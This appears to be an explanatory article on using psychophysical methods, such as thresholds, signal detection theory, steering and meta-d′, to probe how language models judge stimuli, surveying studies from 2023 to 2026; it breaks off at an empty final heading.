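# Psychophysics and perceptual illusions as probes of language models

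## What does it mean to do psychophysics on a language model?

Psychophysics measures how an observer's responses depend on controlled changes in a stimulus. It began in nineteenth-century Germany as a quantitative study of sensation, and researchers on vision, hearing and touch still rely on it. Since about 2023, and mostly in 2025 and 2026, researchers have applied its methods to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The basic experiment requires only that an experimenter vary the input step by step and count the answers, which is possible with a language model even though it has no eyes or skin.

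Psychophysics grew out of Ernst Heinrich Weber's proposal in the 1830s that the smallest increase a person can notice is a roughly constant share of what is already there. *Psychophysical Methods*, a textbook chapter from the City University of New York, puts that share, called the Weber fraction, at about 5 percent for weights under good conditions. Someone holding 100 grams notices an extra 5, while someone holding 200 needs an extra 10. Weber's student Gustav Fechner wanted to measure the sensation itself. No instrument measures how heavy something feels, so he used the smallest noticeable increase, or just noticeable difference, as his unit. If each of these steps adds the same amount of sensation, perceived heaviness grows with the logarithm of weight, and each doubling of weight adds an equal amount of heaviness. Fechner set this out in 1860 in *Elemente der Psychophysik*, the book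 that gave the field its name. Later researchers disputed his assumption that the steps are equal.

### From judgments to mechanisms

Fechner studied sensation, which he could not observe directly, by testing which stimuli people could tell apart. Most of psychophysics still works this way, using a few measures that each support a different inference.

A threshold is the stimulus strength, or the difference in strength, at which responses reach a chosen level of performance. The most reliable way to find one is to present many strengths in random order, many times each, and plot how often the observer says "yes". In CUNY's example, a person never sees a light of 1 unit, always sees one of 36 units, and sees one of 17.5 units half the time. This plot, called the psychometric function, is shaped like a stretched S. Hexley, Morimoto and Spitschan (2023) explain in *Psychophysics* that the curve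 slopes because the visual system is noisy, so the same light produces a response only some of the time. If the system responded identically to identical lights, the curve would jump from never to always at a single brightness. The curve's position is therefore evidence about sensitivity, and its steepness is evidence about internal noise. Failures of discrimination are also informative. Computer screens need only three primary colours because the human retina has three classes of cone cell, and a fourth primary would add no colour information that a person could use.

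The point of subjective equality is the value at which an observer judges a test stimulus equal to a reference. It measures distortions in perception rather than its limits. If it differs from true equality in a consistent direction, the observer is experiencing an illusion. For example, a square filled with vertical lines looks wider than an identical square filled with horizontal lines, which looks taller, as Hermann von Helmholtz noted more than 150 years ago. Kirsch and Kunde (2023), in *On the origin of the Helmholtz's square illusion*, measured the effect by holding one figure constant and varying the other from 77.5 to 122.5 percent of its size. On average, the 18 students whose answers they analysed judged the two equal when the varying figure was 4 to 9 percent larger.

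That number measures the size of the illusion but doesn't explain its cause. Kirsch and Kunde suspected that attention stretches along the lines, so that fewer neurons respond to the figure in that direction and it looks shorter. To test this, they flashed ovals just before the figures, elongated either along the lines or across them. Their account predicts a larger illusion when the ovals match the lines, whereas a student who simply reported the shape of the oval would produce the opposite pattern. Height judgments moved as the account predicts, though no two conditions differed reliably in pairwise comparisons, and width judgments tended the other way. This first experiment was weak evidence about Helmholtz's squares, but its reasoning is typical of the field. An illusion becomes evidence for a mechanism when the mechanism predicts how a further change to the stimulus will shift the point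 of subjective equality, and a rival explanation predicts something else.

Adaptation is a change in the response to a stimulus caused by earlier exposure to the same or another stimulus. After someone looks for a while at a line that leans left, an upright line seems to lean right. The usual explanation is that neurons tuned to the leftward tilt respond less after the exposure, which shifts the balance of responses away from that tilt. If so, the aftereffect is evidence that something in the visual system responds selectively to tilt. Psychologists nicknamed adaptation their microelectrode because it supports such inferences.

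The inference can fail. In *A tilt after-effect for images of buildings*, Ismail, Solomon and colleagues (2016) give the example of a face that looks more feminine after exposure to masculine ones. Perhaps the brain has cells selective for masculinity, or perhaps a thick eyebrow has tired a few cells that respond to thick shapes. Expectations can also change people's answers without changing what they see. For their own experiment, the researchers filtered photographs of tilted houses so that the adapting and test pictures had almost no line orientations in common. An aftereffect of 0.65 degrees remained. Scrambling the adapting picture to remove its structure reduced the effect to 0.20 degrees, which suggests a mechanism that responds to the tilt of a scene, not only the tilt of its edges.

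In each of these arguments, experimenters infer a hidden mechanism from behaviour, but they can often observe the mechanism in a language model.

### How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

Most modern language models use an architecture called the transformer. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each token position, called the residual stream, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which reads from it and adds to it. Within each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and feed-forward blocks transform what is already there. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model used in several of the experiments, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Some heads have recognisable functions, and *When Context Misleads* (2026) cites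 research on heads that locate repeated words and copy them.

After the last layer, the vector at the final position gives a probability for every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the whole computation again.

Information in this design flows only forwards through the text. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that if a prompt presents a passage and then asks a question about it, the model processes the passage before it reaches the question, and the passage can affect the answer only through the positions that come after it. An experimenter can therefore ask where between the passage and the answer a misjudgment enters.

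Most models exist in two versions. Pretraining on large text collections produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate example dialogues and then rewarding answers that people or other models prefer. The two versions can respond differently to the same stimulus, so it matters which one a psychophysicist tests. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) with their post-trained versions, and found that post-training mainly changed the readout, the process that turns represented information into an answer.

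### Reading and changing activations

A model's activations are the vectors it computes for each token at each layer. Anyone with the model's weights can record all the activations, alter some and rerun the computation. Four techniques recur in the experiments.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) used linear regression to recover the logarithm of a written number from the activations of Mistral-7B. Probes are easy to fit, so their results are easy to overrate. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) trained a probe on 26 numbers, each represented by thousands of values. It fitted perfectly at every layer, but with so many values and so few numbers, a perfect fit is uninformative about any layer. Testing a probe on items it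 has not seen addresses this problem. But Laubrock stresses that even information a probe can decode may play no part in the model's answer.

Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between a model's activations with the distances a theory predicts. Cacioli computed the distance between activations for all 325 pairs of the same 26 numbers. If the model spaces numbers logarithmically, 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 100 and 200, but if it spaces them evenly, the second gap should be ten times the first. A rank correlation then shows which prediction fits better, and the method doesn't require training a classifier.

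Both techniques are only observational. In activation patching, the experimenter intervenes by replacing or shifting activations during a run to see whether the output changes. Laubrock, for instance, ran a base model on a prompt, stored its activations at the question, and inserted them into the post-trained model at the same place. If the answers then resemble those of the base model, the inserted activations carried the difference between the two models' answers. In steering, the variant that shifts activations, the experimenter adds a vector, such as one that points from the average activations for human-written texts towards the average for AI-written ones. A large enough shift in any direction will disturb a model, so a steering experiment needs random vectors of the same length as a control. Even an effect specific to the chosen vector can arise through a different mechanism from the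 one the experimenter had in mind.

Laubrock lists terms that have different meanings in psychology and machine learning. A probe in psychology is a test stimulus. Attention in psychology is selection among stimuli, but in a transformer it is the operation that copies information between positions. Sensitivity in psychophysics is how well an observer separates signal from noise, regardless of any bias toward one answer, while in machine learning it often means the share of positive cases that a classifier detects.

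### Stimulus, response and noise

Hexley and colleagues allow that any organism with overt behaviour, or a computational algorithm, can be a psychophysical observer. Some parts of a psychophysical experiment carry over to language models better than others.

The stimulus is most often text. Cacioli placed numbers in plain sentences such as "The number [N] is a quantity". The stimulus can also be an image if the model accepts them. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (2026) presented optical illusions to Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet models, along with control images in which the compared parts actually differed by 10 percent. The experimenter can also bypass the input and add a vector directly to the model's activations, using the vector's length as the stimulus strength. The closest equivalent in neuroscience is electrical stimulation of a few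 neurons.

Laboratories that test people calibrate their screens to make sure the monitor emits the light the program requested. Tokenization creates a similar problem for text. Llama-3 receives 25 of Cacioli's 26 numbers as single tokens, while Mistral-7B receives each of the 26 as several tokens. The same sentence can therefore be a slightly different stimulus for each model.

An experimenter can treat either the answer the model writes or the probabilities behind it as the response. Laubrock asked in German whether a text came from a human or an AI, and took the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words. He averaged over both orders of the answer options, because models often favour an option for its position. His main comparisons excluded any condition in which the model gave the two words a combined probability below 30 percent. This method gives a graded response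 from a handful of runs, whereas a human observer would need dozens of trials. But it is a less direct measure of behaviour, because in most of his conditions the graded preference varied from text to text while the answer a user would have seen hardly changed.

Noise is the part of psychophysics that carries over worst to language models. A person shown the same faint light twenty times will give a mixture of answers, but a model set to choose the most probable token each time (a "temperature" of zero) will give the same answer twenty times, apart from tiny numerical differences between chips. To get the variation that makes a human curve slope, experimenters can have the model choose tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, or they can reword the sentence and vary the numbers slightly. Cacioli did the latter, using five carrier sentences for the activation measurements and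 shifting values by up to 15 percent for the comparison task. Random choice adds variation after the computation has finished, whereas rewording shows how much the computation depends on irrelevant context. Either method may produce a slope that looks human but has a different cause.

Personality questionnaires also come from psychology, but giving one to a model is not psychophysics. An item about how talkative one is has no physical strength to vary and no correct answer, and the response is a self-description. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave standard questionnaires to 12 post-trained models and then tested the same models on tasks that involved risk, social bias, honesty and conformity. About 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52 percent of those ran in the direction that research on people predicts,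 compared with 50 percent expected by chance. One model, Qwen3 235B, did better than chance. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, examined activations while models predicted how real students would fill in psychological scales, but this was not psychophysics either, because the experimenters had no stimulus whose strength they could vary.

### Three aims

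Researchers run these experiments for at least three reasons, and a result that serves one of them can be nearly worthless for another.

Some researchers want to predict human judgments. The best-known early example is *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, by Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023). They began with a thought experiment. If explorers reached a planet whose inhabitants had gone and left only an archive of text, how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world could the explorers recover? In place of the explorers, the researchers used GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have long since replaced. They asked the models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument timbres. The models received only descriptions, such as a colour's hexadecimal code. Each prompt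 included three example pairs with human ratings, and the researchers averaged ten ratings for every pair.

The best model's ratings correlated with people's at .92 for pitch, .89 for loudness and colour, .57 for consonants, .54 for taste and .42 for timbre. Four of the six human datasets came from published work that may have been in the models' training data. The pitch and consonant data were new, and on these GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another (.90 for pitch and .46 for consonants). The ratings also matched known patterns in human perception, with tones an octave apart rated unusually similar and colours arranged in the familiar wheel. Although GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, its advantage over the older models was no larger for colour (.15) than for pitch (.16).

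In a second task, GPT-4 named 330 colour samples in English and Russian. It reproduced the Russian division of blue into a darker *siniy* and a lighter *goluboy*, but it called 46 samples turquoise, compared with 15 for people.

Marjieh and colleagues interpret these results as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains. The data support that interpretation, but they do not show that GPT-4 perceives anything or how it arrived at its ratings. When asked to explain its pitch ratings, GPT-4 referred to octaves and harmonic ratios, as one would expect of a system that had learned music theory from text.

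Other researchers ask whether models behave like human observers. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025) treats models as black boxes and reports that Llama-4 Maverick's estimates of line length drift towards the average of the series, as people's do. *The Machine's Internal Clock* (2026) tested five illusions of time with 6,684 pairs of written scenarios, and on average models chose in the same direction as people, but more strongly. Such matches are hard to interpret because descriptions of human illusions are common in the training data, so a model can give the human answer because it has learned what people say. Haiku and Sonnet rarely gave the illusory answer when asked which line was physically longer or which patch was physically brighter, but usually gave it when asked how things looked, even after the prompt had stated the truth. *The Machine's Internal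 Clock* covers only outputs and reasoning traces, and lists the lack of internal evidence as a limitation.

The remaining aim, and the main subject from here on, is to find out how a model works. The model need not resemble people for this purpose. Experimenters choose a stimulus because a proposed mechanism predicts a particular error on it, and they can check the prediction in both the model's answers and its activations.

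Cacioli's results show why it matters to check both a model's answers and its activations. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, the activations for numbers, durations and distances all had compressed, roughly logarithmic spacing, consistent with Weber's law. Yet both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances. Cacioli also shifted activations along the direction that encodes size, which affected number comparisons most specifically in early layers, where the logarithmic spacing was weakest. The answers alone might have led a researcher to conclude that these models have no ordered representation of duration, while the spacing alone might have suggested that they perceive duration much as people do.

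Outside researchers can run such checks only on models whose weights are available, and these tend to be small. The models Cacioli tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Laubrock cautions that the misjudgments he found in models of up to 12 billion parameters might be weaker or absent in larger ones.

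## How are a model's thresholds and response biases measured?

An experimenter can measure thresholds and response biases from a model's answers alone, so the methods also work on commercial models whose weights are not public. But every answer depends on both the threshold and the bias, which makes them hard to separate. A model can answer "yes" to a faint pattern because its activations carry the pattern clearly, or because it answers "yes" to almost anything.

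### From yes-rates to a threshold

In a threshold experiment on a model, the experimenter varies one property, such as the contrast of a pattern, and records the share of "yes" answers at each level or the probability the model gives to that word. With people, the program often picks each level in light of the last few answers, because volunteers get tired. Models don't, so an experimenter can simply run every level. The next step is to fit a smooth curve through the points. A common choice is the Weibull function:

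P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) · [1 − exp(−(x/α)^β)]

Here x is the stimulus strength, α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The guess rate γ is the share of "yes" answers when there is no stimulus. The lapse rate λ is the share of unmistakable stimuli the observer misses. The curve therefore runs from γ up to 1 − λ. If both rates are zero, it passes 50 percent at x = α(ln 2)^(1/β), and many experimenters take that point as the threshold. In a task with two options, guessing gives 50 percent correct, so experimenters usually set the threshold at 75 percent, halfway between chance and a perfect score. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) uses this 75 percent threshold to compare how well a vision model and people judge which of two charts shows the stronger correlation.

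Leaving out the guess rate can distort a threshold estimate. An observer with β = 2 that answers "yes" to a fifth of all blank images reaches a yes-rate of one half at 0.69α, whereas an observer with the same α and β but no false alarms reaches it at 0.83α. Reading the threshold off the raw curve would therefore make the first observer's threshold 18 percent too low, although both observers detect the stimulus equally well.

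Lapses are easiest to detect on easy trials, where a weak stimulus cannot explain a mistake. *ALINE* (2025) describes a system that learns which trial to run next, and it picks stimuli at the extremes when its goal is to estimate guess and lapse rates. Researchers usually attribute people's lapses to inattention, and *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) simulates an observer for whom gathering information takes effort. In the simulation, higher rewards lower both error rates and steepen the curve but leave the threshold about the same. A language model cannot vary its effort in this way within a single forward pass, so its lapses need another explanation, such as a refusal or an answer the scoring program failed to parse.

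### Contrast sensitivity in models that see images

People need less contrast to detect stripes of medium width than very broad or very fine ones. Vision scientists describe this with the contrast sensitivity function, which plots sensitivity (one divided by the threshold) against spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of visual angle. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured this function in eight open models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters.

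The researchers used patches of random noise, each filtered to a narrow band of frequencies up to 32 cycles per degree. They chose noise over the regular stripes of older experiments because the patches can differ while their frequency content stays the same. Contrast took 160 values from 0 to 0.8. For each combination of frequency, contrast and prompt, they showed the model 10 different patches and asked a yes-or-no question such as "Is there a pattern in the image?" They then fitted a Weibull curve for each frequency and prompt, found the contrast at which it reached 50 percent "yes", and averaged that contrast over 25 prompts.

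No model matched people in both the shape and the height of the curve. Qwen2.5-VL-3B came closest in shape, correlating at .86 with a standard human curve, while the 7-billion-parameter version correlated at only .31. LLaVA-1.5-7B had the smallest error in absolute sensitivity, but its correlation was .54. The models were mostly less sensitive than people at low frequencies, and some were more sensitive at high ones.

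The comparison along the frequency axis depends on how many pixels span one degree of visual angle. For a person, the known distance from the screen fixes this number. A model has no viewing distance, so the researchers assumed 64 pixels per degree. A different value would shift every model's curve along that axis relative to the human curve.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. The 25 prompts replaced "pattern" with words like "structure", "motif" or "noise", added adjectives like "detectable" or "evident", or changed the word order. Answers from the InternVL2.5 models varied a lot across prompts, while those from LLaVA-1.5-7B varied less. Some of this variation is reasonable, since an image of filtered noise may well contain "a noise" but no "motif". Consistency alone also doesn't show that the measurement is good, because a model that always gave the same answer would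 be consistent too.

An observer might reasonably call a pattern "detectable" but not "evident", so its threshold would depend on which word the question used, even though it saw the same thing. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues cannot separate such a change in willingness to say yes from a change in vision, because their Weibull function has no guess rate and so equals zero at zero contrast, whatever the model answered to blank images.

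Some evidence suggests that the curves measure more than a tendency to answer "yes". In InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B, removing a band of frequencies from photographs, or adding noise in that band, hurt object recognition most where the measured sensitivity peaked. The researchers picked these two models to represent those with a clear peak, so the check doesn't cover models with flat or irregular curves.

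### Thresholds in frontier models

The same procedure works for non-visual judgments. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 recent models problems about steel beams and spinning disks, with loads and speeds set at known percentages above or below the point of collapse. The models could either solve each problem or report that it had no solution.

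Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs, including ones only 0.01 percent past the limit, and accepted all 70 valid ones. Their thresholds must be at or below 0.01 percent, but the experiment cannot locate them more precisely. Claude Fable 5.1 showed a transition on one set of beams, rejecting none of the six that were 0.03 percent beyond collapse and all six that were 0.1 percent beyond. Such an abrupt jump places the threshold between those two levels but gives almost no information about the slope. This threshold did not hold generally, since Fable missed larger violations in other sets.

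A measured threshold depends on the task as well as the model, and changing the question could move these results further than changing the stimulus. Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams in the main experiment, some of them 30 percent beyond collapse, although it calculated the limits precisely when asked for them separately. On a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible one when asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, but accepted some of the same designs when asked for a full answer.

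GPT-6-Luna's results show why the valid designs were needed. The model rejected 19 of the 20 impossible beams, but it also rejected 18 of the 38 valid beams and disks, so the first score alone would overstate how well it distinguishes impossible designs from valid ones.

### Separating sensitivity from criterion

Signal detection theory handles cases like GPT-6-Luna's. It assumes that each trial gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from trial to trial. Evidence is higher on average when a signal is present, but the two distributions overlap, and the observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a fixed criterion. Two proportions are enough to recover the model's parameters: the hit rate H, the share of signal trials with a "yes", and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of noise trials with a "yes". If both distributions are normal with equal spread, then

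d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

where z converts a proportion into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is zero halfway between them, positive for an observer reluctant to say "yes" and negative for one that says it readily.

Suppose one observer has a hit rate of .84 and a false-alarm rate of .16. Since z(.84) is 0.99 and z(.16) is −0.99, d′ is 1.99 and c is 0. A second observer has a hit rate of .98 and a false-alarm rate of .50, so d′ is 2.05 and c is −1.03. The two separate signal from noise about equally well, but the second looks far better if only hits are counted. With equal numbers of signal and noise trials, the second is correct on 74 percent of trials and the first on 84 percent. If nine trials in ten contain a signal, the second is correct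 on 93 percent and the first still on 84 percent.

In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) asked five vision-language models whether a street photograph had been taken within 150 metres of a claimed place. Ranking the models by accuracy reversed their order by sensitivity (d′), because some accepted claims much more readily than others. Zhang and Wang therefore define the threshold as the distance between the claimed and true places at which d′ reaches 1. A model cannot improve this threshold by answering "yes" more often. None of the five reached a d′ of 1 at the tolerance needed for a practical use such as checking a driver's drop-off photo.

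### Is sampling temperature a criterion?

Experimenters usually move a person's criterion by changing the rewards. If false alarms carry a larger penalty, people say "yes" less often, but their ability to tell signal from noise stays the same. Temperature looks like a natural equivalent for language models. The program divides the scores of all possible next tokens by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out.

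*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested the analogy on three models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, and Mistral-7B-Instruct). Each model answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. A trial counted as signal if the model's answer was correct and as noise if it was wrong. The evidence was the answer's average log probability per token. High sensitivity means that correct answers tend to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, so the experiment measures how well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

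Graded evidence allows a fuller analysis than a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates. Cacioli divided the probabilities into 20 bins, treated each boundary as a possible criterion, and plotted the resulting hit rates against the false-alarm rates. The area under this curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. If changing the temperature only moved the criterion, the AUC would stay constant.

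From the lowest temperature to the highest, the AUC rose by .07 to .15 in all six combinations of model and dataset, exceeding the .016 limit set in advance for a negligible change. The criterion, c, also shifted. For base Llama on trivia questions, c went from −2.51 to −1.43 and the AUC from .75 to .86, while accuracy fell from 59 to 34 percent.

The measured sensitivity improved while the answers got worse, so the rise in AUC isn't evidence that the model has more knowledge. Raising the temperature changes the answers the model writes, and those answers are the stimuli, whereas a person who adopts a stricter criterion still faces the same stimuli. At a higher temperature, the model probably produces more wrong answers that are unlikely, and these are easy to distinguish from correct ones.

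Cacioli also fitted a version of signal detection theory in which the two distributions may have different spreads. Sensitivity is then measured by dₐ, the distance between the means divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. The slope of a plot of z-scored hit rates against z-scored false-alarm rates estimates the spread of the noise relative to that of the signal. All 42 slopes were below 1, which suggests that probabilities vary more among correct answers than among wrong ones. One plausible reason is that a model recalls some facts easily and others barely.

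However, these fits should be interpreted cautiously. For base Llama on trivia, the slope was 0.78, but the ratio from the full statistical fit was 1.17, which would instead mean that wrong answers were more variable. The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two models. At a temperature of 1, Mistral had a higher dₐ than instruction-tuned Llama (1.97 against 1.39) but a lower AUC (.71 against .77). Cacioli attributes Mistral's high values to sparsely filled bins, and with bins of equal size its dₐ fell to about 1.5. The evidence measure also gives higher scores to fluent text. When he had the models score reference answers they had not written, they often gave correct ones a lower probability than their own mistakes.

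Instructions might also move the criterion. In Cacioli's small models, a prompt that urged caution barely shifted it, but lowered sensitivity and produced refusals on 8 to 11 percent of questions. Laubrock had more success with prompts that stated how common the signal was. Raising the stated share of AI-written texts from 20 to 80 percent moved the criterion in 48 of 72 comparisons and changed d′ by only 0.14 on average. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both shares, so the criterion had no room to move.

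### Flipping the evidence

A criterion estimated from hits and false alarms depends on the items in the test. A model can look cautious on one benchmark and reckless on another because the second contains more wrong cases that are easy to mistake for right ones. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a test with a fixed zero point to avoid this problem. Each question describes a physical state and a tool, and the model judges whether using the tool would be wise.

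The questions come in sets of four. One set pairs each of two tools, a humidifier and an industrial dehumidifier, with each of two rooms, one very dry and one dangerously wet. The humidifier is right for the dry room, the dehumidifier is right for the wet one, and each is wrong for the other room. All four questions need the same knowledge of what the tools do, so a model that uses this knowledge but not the state of the room will fail half of them. The strength of the evidence is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room. This score is |v| − |v + m|, where v is the room's signed distance from normal and m is the change the tool makes. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a room two steps too dry scores +2, and a dehumidifier that removes three steps from the same room scores −3. The right answer is "yes" if the score is above zero and "no" otherwise.

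Dong and colleagues put 1,880 such questions to 44 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and fitted a logistic curve to each model's yes-rate. The slope of the curve is the model's sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50 percent is its criterion. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, and it agreed with d′ on three of four existing benchmarks about when to act. The criterion did not depend on size in this way across families. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, although they have the same number of parameters.

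The yes-rate rose mostly in a single step between scores of −1 and 0. Across the 21 models with the best-determined criteria, the median yes-rate was between 13 and 17 percent for scores of −3 to −1 and between 40 and 52 percent for scores of 0 to +3. The models responded to whether a tool helped but not to how much it helped. A step function predicted held-out answers about as well as the logistic curve did. In 9 of the 21 models, the fitted curve crosses 50 percent at the criterion, but the observed yes-rate never reached 50 percent. The researchers therefore use the criterion's sign and rank and put little weight on its exact value.

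### Preferences for a word or a position

Eighteen of those 21 models were conservative, meaning they said "yes" less often than the rule warranted. A model might do this because it demands strong evidence before recommending a tool, or because it favours the word "no". To separate the two, Dong and colleagues reversed the question in 16 models and asked, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. "No" now recommends the tool. A preference b for the word "no" therefore raises the criterion in the original wording and lowers it in the reversed one:

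original criterion = τ + b

reversed criterion = τ − b

The average of the two criteria gives τ, the demand for evidence, and half their difference gives b. Qwen3.5-27B had a criterion of about +3.1 in the original wording and −3.4 in the reversed one. Values this extreme lie beyond the range of the scores, so only their direction is reliable. They show that the model mostly said "no" to both questions. Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B behaved this way, and their apparent caution was a preference for the word "no". The other 12 models remained conservative after the correction.

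Models can also prefer an answer because of its position. Suppose a model picks the first option 95 percent of the time when that option is correct and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. If the correct answer comes first in half the trials, the model scores 67.5 percent. An observer with the same sensitivity and no position preference would score about 76 percent. Balancing the order keeps the preference from raising accuracy, but the preference still lowers it. To separate the preference from sensitivity, one can treat "first option correct" as the signal and compute d′, which measures sensitivity, and c, which measures the position preference.

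Answer order can also affect sensitivity. Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of models by sensitivity stayed much the same when they rephrased the question or wrote "Answer No or Yes", with rank correlations of .87 to .94. When they offered lettered options with "no" first, the correlation fell to .58, a change that a study using only one order could not detect.

### Moving one without the other

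If sensitivity and criterion are separate properties of a model, it should be possible to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this in three ways.

The researchers first steered models along the direction of a probe trained to predict a model's own "yes" and "no" answers. On a benchmark about when to call a software tool, this shifted the criterion towards calling the tool in all five main models. Mistral-Small-24B's rate of calling the tool rose from 37 to 55 percent, and its criterion, c, fell from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by 3 points. For each model, the researchers had picked a steering strength that kept d′ within 25 percent of its starting value, so d′ stayed stable partly because of how they chose the strength. Across 16 models, the criterion shifted significantly in 11, and only 4 of those also passed both controls. One control compared the effect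 with that of steering along random and orthogonal directions, and the other checked that the effect survived removing known directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

They then made the change permanent by training each of four models to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy. On questions held out of training, Qwen3-8B's criterion went from +2.33 to −2.11, while its slope did not change significantly (0.47 to 0.55). The other three models showed a similar pattern, and training on a copy steered in a random direction had little effect. A statistical test ruled out a meaningful change in sensitivity for two of the four models and was inconclusive for the other two. On questions with yes/no answers, most of the shift was a stronger bias toward the word "yes". Some of it was more general, since in two models it also appeared on tests that did not use the words "yes"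 and "no", and was larger there than after training that only encouraged "yes".

Training on the correct answers changed both sensitivity and the criterion, whereas steering and its distilled version changed mainly the criterion. Sensitivity at least doubled in two models and more than quadrupled in gemma-3-12b, from 0.36 to 1.56. Accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points across the four models, and the criterion moved close to zero. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to other benchmarks.

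A change in criterion matters most when one kind of error is much worse than the other. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B judge from photographs whether buildings were safe after an earthquake. The model flagged 10 of the 37 unsafe buildings in the test set and none of the 28 others, which gives a d′ of 1.52 and a very conservative c of +1.35. Zhou then steered the model with the difference between its average activations on frightening and neutral pictures, which had been screened to exclude damaged buildings. The steered model flagged 28 of the unsafe buildings and 10 of the others. The criterion dropped by 1.52 and d′ by 0.49. Steering with a random direction or a happiness direction had no significant effect.

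With only 65 buildings, the d′ estimates are fragile. The unsteered model raised no false alarms, and a rate of zero has an infinite z-score, so Zhou used a common correction that adds half a case to each count and one to each total. If the unsteered model had raised one false alarm, the same formula would have given a d′ of 1.03, the same as after steering. The criterion would still have shifted, but sensitivity would not have fallen.

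Zhou's pipeline had two stages, in which the model first described the damage and then chose a safety rating. Steering only the description produced 94 percent of the effect, so the change seems to have happened largely in what the model reported seeing, before it chose a rating. A shift in the criterion, c, does not necessarily mean that the model required less evidence, because adding the same amount of evidence to every building would have the same effect on hits and false alarms. d′ and c would have the same values in both cases.

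### Measuring confidence with meta-d′

A model that gives a confidence rating with each answer judges both the stimulus and its own answer. It is hard to compare models on the second judgment, because a model that does the task well has more information for judging its answers. Its confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones more sharply for that reason alone.

Psychologists deal with this by computing meta-d′, the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the recorded confidence ratings if it used all its evidence when making them. Meta-d′ is in the same units as d′, so they can divide it by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the evidence available to the original judgment. A ratio of 0.7 means that they are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with 70 percent of the actual sensitivity.

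*Measuring the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) computed the ratio for three models from 2025. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. The first task used 20,000 sentences, and the other two used 10,000 each. The table gives d′, meta-d′ and their ratio, in that order.

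| Task | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Mistral-Medium-2508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 3.24 / 2.77 / .86 | 3.24 / 2.25 / .69 | 3.27 / 2.94 / .90 |
| Spoken or written | 2.31 / 2.00 / .87 | 2.52 / 1.65 / .65 | 2.30 / 1.77 / .77 |
| Deleted "the" | 2.84 / 2.35 / .83 | 1.26 / 0.89 / .71 | 1.24 / 0.86 / .69 |

All the ratios are below 1, and how the models compare depends on the task. With positive and negative sentences, the three models had nearly the same d′, but DeepSeek's ratings were clearly less informative. With deleted words, GPT-5's meta-d′ was more than two and a half times that of the others, mostly because GPT-5 was much better at spotting deletions. The difference in ratios was too uncertain to meet the researchers' standard for a meaningful difference.

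The method relies on the assumptions of signal detection theory, and Cacioli's slopes suggest that one of them, equal spread, may be a poor assumption for language models. Servajean and Servajean note recent doubts about whether the ratio is fully independent of d′ and of a general tendency to give high ratings. On the third task, Mistral used almost only two of the five confidence levels, which leaves little variation to fit.

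In a separate experiment, the models gave no ratings, and the prompt sometimes said that one of the two answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in every task. With positive and negative sentences, its c ranged from −0.63 to +0.93 depending on which answer was risky, while DeepSeek's ranged from 0.14 to 0.31. GPT-5's shift resembles how people respond to rewards much more than the effects of temperature or Cacioli's cautious prompts do. GPT-5's d′ also differed by up to 41 percent between conditions in the deleted-word task, so its criterion wasn't all that changed.

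### What counts as noise?

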